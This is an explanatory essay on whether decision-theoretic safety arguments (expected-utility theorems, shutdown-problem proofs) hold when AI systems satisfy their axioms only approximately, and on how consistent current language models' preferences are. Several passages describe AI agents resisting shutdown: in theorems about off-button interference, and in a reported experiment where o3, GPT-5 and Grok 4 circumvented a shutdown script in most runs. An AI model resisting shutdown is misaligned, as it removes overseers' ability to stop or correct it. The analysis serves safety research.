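# Do decision-theoretic safety guarantees survive when their axioms hold only approximately?

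## What do representation theorems say, and how do safety arguments use them?

Much of decision theory rests on representation theorems. A representation theorem sets out a few conditions on an agent's preferences, called axioms, and proves that any agent meeting all of them chooses as though it were maximising some function. Usually that function is expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities.

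Writers on AI safety have used these theorems for nearly two decades to predict how advanced systems will behave, to show why some of them would resist shutdown, and more recently to decide what to train into them. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the theorems concern agents that satisfy the axioms exactly, and a trained AI system satisfies them roughly at best. A small violation of an axiom weakens some conclusions slightly but invalidates others entirely, and it takes work to tell which are which.

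### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Most later results build on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. Its subject is lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a known probability for each. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, work with four that make a convenient example:

- Lottery A: an 80% chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing.
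- Lottery B: $3,000 for certain.
- Lottery C: a 20% chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing.
- Lottery D: a 25% chance of $3,000, otherwise nothing.

The theorem has four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for every two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the use of these results in AI safety, gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. A lack of preference that persists despite such an improvement is called a preferential gap, and completeness rules out these gaps.

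*Transitivity*: if the agent prefers B to A and A to D, it prefers B to D.

*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z with a high enough chance of X over Y, and it prefers Y over some gamble with a low enough chance of X. So an agent that prefers more money to less must accept some small risk of getting nothing for a chance at $4,000 instead of a sure $3,000.

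Under *independence*, if one lottery is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps that ranking. Lotteries C and D amount to a 25% chance of playing A and B, respectively, and a 75% chance of nothing. An agent that prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C. But when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran this experiment, as Chambers and Echenique recount, 82% of respondents preferred B to A and 83% preferred C to D, so at least 65% must have made both choices and violated the axiom.

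These four conditions are enough to construct the utility function. The best outcome, $4,000, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, nothing, gets 0. The utility of $3,000 is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure $3,000 and a lottery that pays $4,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Completeness and continuity guarantee that such a p exists. If p is 0.9, independence lets us replace $3,000 inside any lottery with a 90% chance of $4,000 without changing how much the agent likes the lottery. Lottery D, a 25% chance of $3,000, becomes a 22.5% chance of $4,000. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility: 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.225 for D. The agent therefore prefers B to A and D to C, as independence requires. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying all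 the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves every decision the same.

The result describes an agent's choices, not what goes on inside it. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how to interpret the theorem, adds that the utilities do not measure well-being and cannot be compared between agents. It also describes what remains of the theorem without the continuity axiom. Someone might prefer green socks to red ones, yet refuse to give up any chance of immortality, however small, to get them. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1952 that such an agent maximises a ranked list of utilities, in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones tie.

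Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation in 1963 by letting acts result in lotteries with known odds. John Harsanyi's theorem shows that if a group and its members all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) gives an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which the group's utility stays within ε/2 of such a weighted sum at every option.

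### Prediction, incentives and design

Safety arguments first used representation theorems to predict how AI systems would behave. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) forecast that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and would strive to "approximate rational economic behavior". *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the classic statement of the argument that grew out of this forecast. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and after three swaps it will have its original fruit and three fewer pennies. On this argument, capable agents will not waste what they value in this way, so they will behave like maximisers of expected utility, and such maximisers are likely to gather resources and resist shutdown.

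*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the middle step of that argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need assumptions that an artificial agent might not meet. The argument has another weakness, which is important for measuring violations. If utilities can attach to whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The axioms therefore constrain behaviour only after someone has specified which options count as different. Even the fruit trader looks consistent if "an apple at noon" and "an apple at one o'clock" are different goods.

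Other papers use axioms to prove that certain agents have an incentive to interfere with their own off switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Given transitivity and five other conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it has the opposite preference. A second theorem shows that agents with no preference about the button are rare. For example, a research agent might prefer discovering more facts to fewer, and have six possible short careers (discovering zero to five facts) and six possible long ones. If its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available, it can lack a preference in at most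 6 of the 36 pairings of a short career with a long one, so it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

Critics dispute how much these results imply about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the agent in the first theorem has received no request to stop. A request would change the agent's beliefs about what happens if it carries on. The theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories in which it defies a request and histories in which it does not, but an agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent. Other results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concern what most possible reward functions would favour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave.

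Thornley also describes a third way of using the theorems, which he calls "constructive decision theory", in which designers choose axioms simple enough to train into an agent and prove that a safe property follows. If complete preferences cause the trouble, designers can train an agent whose preferences have gaps. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) does this with POST, the condition that the agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which an AI assistant can block or cause its own deactivation, and gives up continuity as well as completeness.

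When an axiom holds only approximately, the consequences depend on whether the theorem is used to warn of danger or to justify trust in a design. If the theorem predicts dangerous behaviour, a violation removes the proof of danger but does not prove the agent safe. Thornley points out that a safe agent must violate at least one of the conditions, but this does not mean that any violation is enough. A design trusted because of a theorem loses that assurance with even the smallest violation, until someone proves a version of the theorem that tolerates such violations.

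### Exact premises, inexact agents

A theorem of the form "if an agent satisfies A exactly, then it satisfies B" implies nothing about an agent that almost satisfies A. Such an agent may come close to satisfying B or be far from it, and both cases occur even in very small examples.

Suppose an agent's valuation of each of the four lotteries differs from the true expected utility by at most ε. Such an agent will generally violate independence. If ε is 0.01, it still makes both choices correctly, because the gap between C and D is 0.025 and two errors of 0.01 add up to at most 0.02. If ε is 0.02, it may choose C over D and lose 0.025. It can never lose more than 2ε on a choice, so halving ε halves the worst possible loss. A stability theorem establishes this kind of behaviour starting from the axiom. For choices among lotteries, Chambers and Echenique prove that a small enough violation of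 the axiom guarantees a nearby expected utility function.

Now suppose an agent with complete preferences values shutdown and continued operation equally, at 10 each. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it; if it interferes, there is no chance. Both actions are worth 10, so the agent has no reason to interfere. If continued operation is worth 10.001 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 10.0005 and interfering is worth 10.001, so an exact maximiser always interferes. A difference of a millionth would have the same effect. Thornley calls this exact indifference "a knife edge".

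The knife-edge agent is stable by the standard of the lottery example. Its two actions are almost equal in value both before and after the change, so it would lose very little by choosing the wrong one. But its choice of action changes abruptly, and that choice is what matters to the people at the button. A proof that small violations of the axioms reduce the agent's utility only slightly may therefore place no limit on how it behaves towards the button.

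### Why trained policies satisfy axioms only roughly

An axiom such as transitivity covers every possible triple of options, but training covers only finitely many. Researchers disagree about how much this leaves undetermined. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that training determines the learned reward function only in the states the agent visited, and that every way of filling in the rest is equally likely. Thorstad, who discusses their work at length, finds this far too pessimistic because models learn general features. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. Thorstad seems right about current language models, but this argument supports only the view that they generalise well, and they would have to generalise perfectly to satisfy an axiom.

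Sampling is another source of inexactness. A language model normally draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The usual definitions of preference don't fit this behavior well. Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y only if it would choose X deterministically, and as lacking a preference if it chooses stochastically. A model that picks X over Y in 98 of 100 runs therefore has no preference between them, and if all its choices are like this, it passes a test of transitivity only because it has no preferences to test. Anyone testing such a model has to use the rates at which it chooses each option and decide how to measure violations from those rates.

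Wording is another problem, because the axioms are about options, while a model responds to a description of them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over all other instructions reduced its rate to 2%. These instructions change more than the wording, since they tell the model what its user wants. Even so, changes this large make it hard to describe a model's preference about shutdown without also quoting the prompt.

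### Two models of noisy choice

The standard way to describe an agent that chooses inconsistently is to keep a single utility function and add random error. In the logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model when the data are paired comparisons, the probability of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(X) − u(Y))/τ))

where τ sets the amount of noise. Equivalently, each option has a strength w = e^(u/τ), and X wins with probability w(X) / (w(X) + w(Y)). Language models draw their next piece of text by the many-option version of this formula, although the scores in that case belong to pieces of text and need not track the value of any outcome. The Thurstone model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, adds a normally distributed error to each utility:

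P(X over Y) = Φ((u(X) − u(Y)) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

Suppose X is better than Y by 1 unit of utility and an agent chooses it 73% of the time. The logit model fits with τ = 1 and the Thurstone model with s = 1.62. With those settings, the chance of choosing the worse option falls as the stakes rise:

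| Utility difference | Logit | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.00004% |

A tester could hardly tell the two noise models apart by observing choices between options of nearly equal value. At a difference of 8, however, their predicted probabilities of a mistake differ by a factor of roughly 800. It is therefore risky to fit a noise model to everyday choices and use it to estimate the probability of rare mistakes in clear-cut cases, which are often the mistakes that matter most for safety.

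Noise also makes the agent's choices less sensitive to small differences in utility. The agent that valued continued operation at 10.001 gained only 0.0005 by interfering with its button. Under the logit model with τ = 1, it would interfere 50.01% of the time, barely more than if it were indifferent. With τ = 0.0001, it would interfere 99.3% of the time. An agent can therefore become more dangerous by growing more consistent, even if its values don't change. All of this assumes that the errors scatter around one fixed utility function, which doesn't obviously fit a model whose rate of resistance drops from around 90% to zero when the user adds an instruction.

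## How can one measure how far an agent is from satisfying an axiom?

An agent's violations of an axiom can be slight in at least four ways. They may be *rare*, if for example only three in a thousand triples of options produce a cycle. They may be *small*, if a slight change in the odds or payoffs would make all the agent's choices consistent. They may be *cheap*, if nobody could make the agent lose much money by trading on them. Or they may be *local*, if they occur only in one kind of situation, such as questions about the agent's own shutdown.

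An agent can be close to satisfying an axiom in one of these senses and far from it in another. The fruit trader violates transitivity on the only triple it faces, but loses just three pennies a round. Another agent might rank a million pairs of medical treatments consistently and then pick a nearly worthless treatment over an excellent one. Its violation is rare, but large and harmful.

### Afriat's efficiency index

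Economists developed most of the measures for shopping data, in which each observation is a set of prices and the basket a consumer bought. If she bought basket A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is the counterpart of transitivity for such data. Her choices violate it if they show, directly or through a chain of purchases, that she likes A at least as much as B, but she bought B when A was cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

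Suppose Maya and Tom each spend $30 a week on rice and beans. In week 1, rice costs $0.50 a kilo and beans cost $1. In week 2, the prices are swapped.

| | Week 1 basket | Its price in week 2 | Week 2 basket | Its price in week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 12 kg rice, 24 kg beans | $24 | 30 kg rice | $15 |
| Tom | 10 kg rice, 25 kg beans | $22.50 | 25 kg rice, 10 kg beans | $22.50 |

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives Maya's purchases as an example, on a smaller scale. Tom is included here for comparison. Both violate GARP because each week they bought one basket when the other was cheaper.

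Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink before the cycle disappears. Maya counts as preferring her basket to another only if the other cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. The basket she passed over cost 50% of her spending in week 1 and 80% in week 2. Once e falls below 0.8, the week 2 comparison no longer counts, so nothing contradicts the week 1 comparison. Her index is therefore 0.8, and Tom's is 0.75.

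*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) sets out what the index guarantees. If a consumer's index is 0.95, there is a single utility function under which she could not have saved more than about 5% on any purchase and still reached the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved almost 5% on at least one purchase.

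This is a modest stability theorem, with ε equal to one minus the index. But it covers only the purchases in the data, and many utility functions can satisfy it, so it leaves much open about what she will buy next.

### Counting choices and counting money

The Houtman–Maks index measures how rare violations are. It is the largest share of observations that one utility function can explain, so 0.94 means that deleting 6% of the choices would make the rest consistent. Maya and Tom both score 0.5, since deleting either week removes the conflict. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which applies revealed preference to survey design, adopts this index because it doesn't require a budget to shrink. This also helps when testing AI models, which usually answer questions rather than spend a budget. But a deleted choice counts the same whether it was wrong by a cent or by the whole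 budget.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure a violation by how much money a trader could make from it. A trader who knows what Maya will buy could buy her week 2 basket at week 1 prices for $15 and her week 1 basket at week 2 prices for $24, then sell her each basket for the $30 she is willing to spend on it. The trader would make $21 on her spending of $60, so her money pump index is 35%. Tom's is $15 on $60, or 25%.

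| Measure | Maya | Tom | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | 0.80 | 0.75 | Maya |
| Houtman–Maks index | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Money pump index | 35% | 25% | Tom |

The ranking reverses because Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in a cycle. In week 2, Maya passed over a basket that was only $6 cheaper, and removing that comparison is enough to break the cycle, even though in week 1 she passed over one that was $15 cheaper. The money pump index is based on the sum of the two amounts.

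The gap between the efficiency index and the money pump can be far wider. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the comparisons are exact ties. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the cycle, so the efficiency index is a perfect 1, yet the money pump can take almost everything the consumer spends. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models with such indices and proves that exact ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous distribution and the model spends its whole budget. Near-ties are still possible, and they would leave the efficiency index just below 1 and the pump almost as large.

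In real data the two measures agree moderately well. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied both to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households, of which 396 violated GARP at least once. The money pump index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly bill of $213. Its correlation with the shortfall in efficiency was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases but only 0.52 for cycles of four, because Afriat's index leaves out more links in longer cycles.

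### What an efficiency of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers interpret an index of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste requires a goal she could have reached for less money, and no utility function fits her choices to define that goal. Even if Maya's goal was simply to own the same baskets, neither the goal nor the index determines how much she wasted. She could have saved $6, or 20% of one week's budget, by buying both baskets in week 2, or $21, or 35% of her total budget, by buying each in the opposite week.

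There is no natural threshold for an acceptable score either. The economist Hal Varian once suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons".

Echenique's other objection is that the efficiency index can give two agents the same score even when one is plainly more stable. For example, two consumers, Alice and Bob, might each have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. At the prices in Echenique's example, both have an efficiency index of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, because making the choices consistent requires deleting one purchase for Alice and five for Bob.

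The score also depends on which choices the agent is offered. In another of Echenique's examples, a consumer with two conflicting sets of preferences has an index of about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and no violation on another.

Polisson and Quah see no problem with interpreting the index if one uses the cost-efficiency wording above. Echenique recommends the same wording, so they disagree less about the mathematics than about how researchers use the index. The index gives a clear bound on the worst purchase, but the example of Alice and Bob shows why it is a poor way to rank people by how rational they are.

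### Distance from expected utility

The indices so far test whether an agent maximises some utility function, but they do not test independence, the axiom that makes the function an expected utility. Suppose a subject divides her money between two accounts, knowing that a fair coin will decide which one pays out. A dollar in account 1 costs twice as much as a dollar in account 2, yet she buys more dollars in account 1. Swapping the two amounts would give her the same chances of the same prizes for less money, so no expected utility maximiser who likes money would choose as she did. Her efficiency index is still 1, because a single choice cannot form a cycle.

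*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) proposes a measure that detects such choices. The agent's beliefs may vary from one decision to the next, but its odds must stay within a factor of 1 + e of the true odds. The measure is the smallest e for which a single risk-averse utility function explains every choice. In the example, the subject must act as though account 1 were at least twice as likely to pay as account 2, so 1 + e is 2 and e is 1.

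The same number has two other readings. The subject may have had the right odds but misperceived relative prices by a factor of up to 1 + e, or the value she placed on money may have shifted between the accounts by that factor. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that the three readings are equivalent: if errors of one kind and size e can explain the data, so can errors of either other kind and the same size. The reason is visible in the condition for an optimal choice when the agent puts some money in both accounts,

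p₁ / p₂ = (μ₁ / μ₂) × (u′(x₁) / u′(x₂))

where p is the price of a dollar in each account, μ its probability of paying out, x the amount in it and u′ the extra utility of one more dollar. Multiplying the price ratio by some factor has the same effect on the equation as dividing the odds or the ratio of marginal utilities by it.

They applied the measure to three large online experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, in which each subject made 25 allocations of this kind. Of 3,724 subjects, only five were exactly consistent with risk-averse expected utility. Among the others, the median e was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the three experiments. So the median subject in each experiment treated a fair coin, at least once, as though the odds were at least 3 to 1.

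Many subjects had an efficiency index of exactly 1, and e varied about as much among them as in the whole sample. A substantial number of these subjects had at least once put more money into the more expensive account. Many people's choices are therefore consistent with maximising some utility function but not with maximising expected utility. The same could be true of an AI model, so a high efficiency score is weak support for any safety argument that relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

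The measure is strict because the worst of the 25 choices determines e. A stray click could therefore produce a high value, although dropping each subject's one or two worst choices left the main patterns unchanged. The measure also counts expected utility maximisers who enjoy gambling as violators. The three economists' statistical test, which allows for some misperception of prices, rejected expected utility for at most 30% of the Dutch subjects, and the result depended heavily on how much misperception they allowed.

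Another limitation is that e depends only on the order of the payoffs, as Andrews points out for the version with subjective beliefs. Someone who puts $10.01 into the expensive account and $10 into the cheap one gets an e of 1, and so does someone who puts in $19 and $1, even though moving a cent would have fixed the first choice.

### Incoherent probabilities

An agent's beliefs can violate the axioms too. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It pays $1.20 in total and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a guaranteed loss, called a Dutch book, is possible exactly when no probability distribution matches the stated probabilities.

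*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, because doubling the size of the tickets doubles the loss without making the beliefs any worse. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that any combination of bets produces. There are several reasonable ways to define size, and a reported rate means little unless the definition is given with it. The forecaster's 20 cents, for example, are 10% of the tickets' combined face value, 17% of the total it could lose on the two bets taken separately, and 25% of the total that the other side could lose.

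Adding up the excess probability is not enough to measure how far an agent is from satisfying an axiom. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) describes two bookmakers who each give three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 150%. Against probabilities of 50%, 50% and 50%, a gambler can guarantee a profit of one third of the amount at risk. Against 60%, 70% and 20%, the guaranteed profit is three sevenths of the amount at risk, which the gambler gets by ignoring the third outcome.

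For probabilities, the size of a violation and the money it can lose can be equal. Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved in 2015 that the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones equals the largest guaranteed loss when each bet has a fixed limit. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) builds on this result. In the rain example, lowering the probabilities by a total of 0.2 makes them coherent, and with bets of at most $1 the guaranteed loss is 20 cents. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a related formula for a model whose present forecast differs from the average forecast it should expect to make after learning more. If the two forecasts differ by at most D in the probability of any event, a bettor can extract up to D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth, or about 9% when D is 0.1. In shopping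 data, the size of a violation and the money it can lose don't generally agree, as the examples of Maya and Tom show.

### Choosing a measure for a safety argument

For an AI agent that buys office supplies, the average cost of its inconsistencies may be a sufficient measure, because small losses add up and large ones are recoverable. But if an agent could disable its own monitoring, the safety argument requires a bound on the worst violation in any situation where that action is available. The bound must be in units comparable with the safety margin, which is the amount by which the safe option's value exceeds the unsafe option's.

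One could make such a comparison with e. Suppose an agent defers to its operator whenever the odds that the operator is right exceed 4 to 1, and the actual odds are 10 to 1. The agent can misjudge the odds by a factor of up to 2.5 before its choice changes, so it can tolerate an e below 1.5. The median subject's e was above 1.5 in all three experiments. We could not tell from a money pump index of 6% whether the agent would defer, because nothing connects a percentage of spending to the odds at which it stops deferring. Even e bounds the agent's errors only for the choices in the data, so applying it to a new decision requires an argument that the errors there will be no larger.

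Relying on averages is especially risky here because they can hide much larger violations. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) reanalyzed the 396 inconsistent households by sampling cycles of every length, whereas the original study covered only cycles of up to four purchases. The average index was again 6%, but each household's worst cycle averaged 9%, and one household had a cycle worth 40% of the spending involved.

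Rarer violations would hardly affect an average. If an agent loses 40% of the stakes through a mistake in one situation out of 10,000, its average loss is 0.004% of the stakes. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but an agent making a million decisions would encounter it around 100 times.

Violations can be local, so tests should target the situations that matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that results change with the prompt and the model version. Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role within each batch of questions, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. This makes sense for measuring a single decision-maker, but it would not reveal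 a model that resists shutdown in only one role if its answers are consistent within each role. Andrews also suggests using a second model to search for choice problems that expose violations, which seems better suited to safety testing than random sampling.

A good score can also mean that the test was too easy. When Echenique, Lee and Shum replaced the 494 households' purchases with random ones on the same budgets, only three or four households violated GARP. The rest would have received perfect scores for random choices.

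## How consistent are the preferences of current language models?

Most tests of language models' preferences use simpler data than shopping baskets. The tester offers two options, records which one the model picks, and looks for a single utility function that fits the answers. In these tests, one utility function predicts more than 90% of a recent model's choices. But models change their answers when a tester adds a neutral option or asks for reasons. Their answers have also so far predicted their performance on other tasks poorly.

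### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 short descriptions of events. These ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two events, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers asked each question ten times with the events in each order, giving 20 answers per pair.

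Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs. The researchers queried 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close in value, and fitted a Thurstone model in which each event has its own average utility and noise level. They then checked the model's predictions on randomly chosen held-out pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted its more frequent answer in 92.0% of those pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered by flipping a coin. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Sparse data may explain some of the 8% of pairs that were predicted wrongly for GPT-4o, since the fit used only 7% of the possible pairs.

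They also drew triples of events at random and found cycles in fewer than 1% of them for the largest models. GPT-4o's own figure seems to be somewhat higher. The paper gives it as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% in base 10. (Natural logarithms would put the coin-flipper's rate at 62%, which is far too high: three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are cycles.)

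To test whether the models' preferences follow expected utility, the researchers added lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.87. The average errors run from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where utilities span about −3 to 3. Even the better models therefore satisfy expected utility only approximately, with an average error of around 5% of the range.

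### Indifference, gaps and the missing neutral answer

Sometimes a model picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options. In such cases GPT-4o tends to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it picks $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They therefore average the two orders and count such a pair as 50–50. Averaging made the fitted utilities markedly more accurate for many models, which supports their interpretation.

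This example is as compatible with a preferential gap as with exact indifference. An offer of $3,100 would distinguish the two, because an exactly indifferent model would then choose the money. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish them.

Their measure of completeness doesn't settle the matter either. It is the average share of the 20 answers that go to the more popular option, which was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin-flipper. Greater confidence shows that a model is more decisive, but an agent with low confidence can also have complete preferences, because completeness permits indifference.

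A forced choice can also produce a ranking where the model would otherwise report none. From questions about saving people with terminal illnesses, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries in that study, in both orders and three times each. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair.

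Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this kind of answer. They note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked outright, but argue that its overall pattern of choices reveals one. Khan and colleagues think the question format creates much of that pattern. The data fit both views, because a model trained to disclaim bias and a model without any would both choose the midpoint. A nearly indifferent model would also choose the midpoint, and its slight preference would be enough to create a ranking when no neutral answer is available.

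A test of transitivity would miss this conflict, because a model that is indifferent between all 11 countries has no cycles, and neither does one that ranks them from first to last. The inconsistency appears only when a tester compares the two formats.

### Wording and format

Khan and colleagues also changed details of the prompts that should not affect the answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the sampling temperature at zero to suppress random variation. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often moved a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

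In a second experiment, models compared 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Ratings changed most when models were asked for reasons first, although on some cultural dimensions this made almost no difference. Ratings also shifted when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, which the change of role might justify. The number of points on the rating scale had a small but statistically significant effect on five of the six dimensions, which is harder to justify.

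Mazeika and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found far more stability. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities fitted to the different versions correlated strongly with one another.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A correlation across a varied list of events depends mostly on large differences, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid strike, and averaging over both orders removes one source of instability before the comparison. Survey opinions and two versions of the same letter involve much smaller differences. A model's broad ranking can therefore be stable while its answers to close questions depend on the format, and a safety argument with a small margin depends on those close questions.

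### Prices, budgets and forecasts

Even a model that ranks items with perfect consistency may be inconsistent about how much they are worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate what a person would pay for an item, as an AI shopping agent might need to do. If a model estimates $20 for an umbrella and $50 for a lamp, it should also estimate that the person would accept the umbrella plus $30 in exchange for the lamp. Ford and colleagues compared such estimates with the best-fitting utility function and concluded that no single function could summarise them faithfully.

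This test is stricter than a search for cycles, which would miss an answer of $45 instead of $30 because the model would still rank the lamp above the umbrella. Expected utility depends on the size of the differences between values, so these errors matter for any argument about how a model weighs risks. However, the model is estimating someone else's preferences, and it could do that badly even if its own preferences were consistent.

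Budget experiments also test more than how a model ranks fixed options. In an early example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 2023) had GPT make 25 budget decisions in each of several domains and scored them with Afriat's efficiency index. Mazeika and colleagues cite this and similar work as evidence that models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks, but they note that those tasks are narrow.

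Andrews proposes a broader version that changes the setting with each batch, so a model might buy groceries in one, allocate a retirement portfolio in another and divide its time between tasks in a third. A tester can score these choices without having correct answers, and can likewise check probability forecasts for incoherence before the outcomes are known.

In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tested forecasts indirectly by comparing the utility of an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, with the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chances. The discrepancy was again smaller in more capable models, but the correlation (−0.68) was weaker than for lotteries with stated odds. Either incoherent probabilities or incoherent utilities could cause a discrepancy, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

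### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers, which produces many pairwise choices. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) showed three models a question and two long answers, and asked which answer people would prefer. They set the temperature to zero, made each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. They then looked for cycles among three answers to the same question.

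| Judge | Agreement with human choices | Cycle rate | Change in agreement when answers swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 4.7% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.4% | 12.2% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 68.3% | 15.3% | −2.0 points |

The three judges agreed with people about equally often, yet Gemini's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its consistency. The last column probably understates how much the order matters, because verdicts that switch from right to wrong cancel those that switch from wrong to right.

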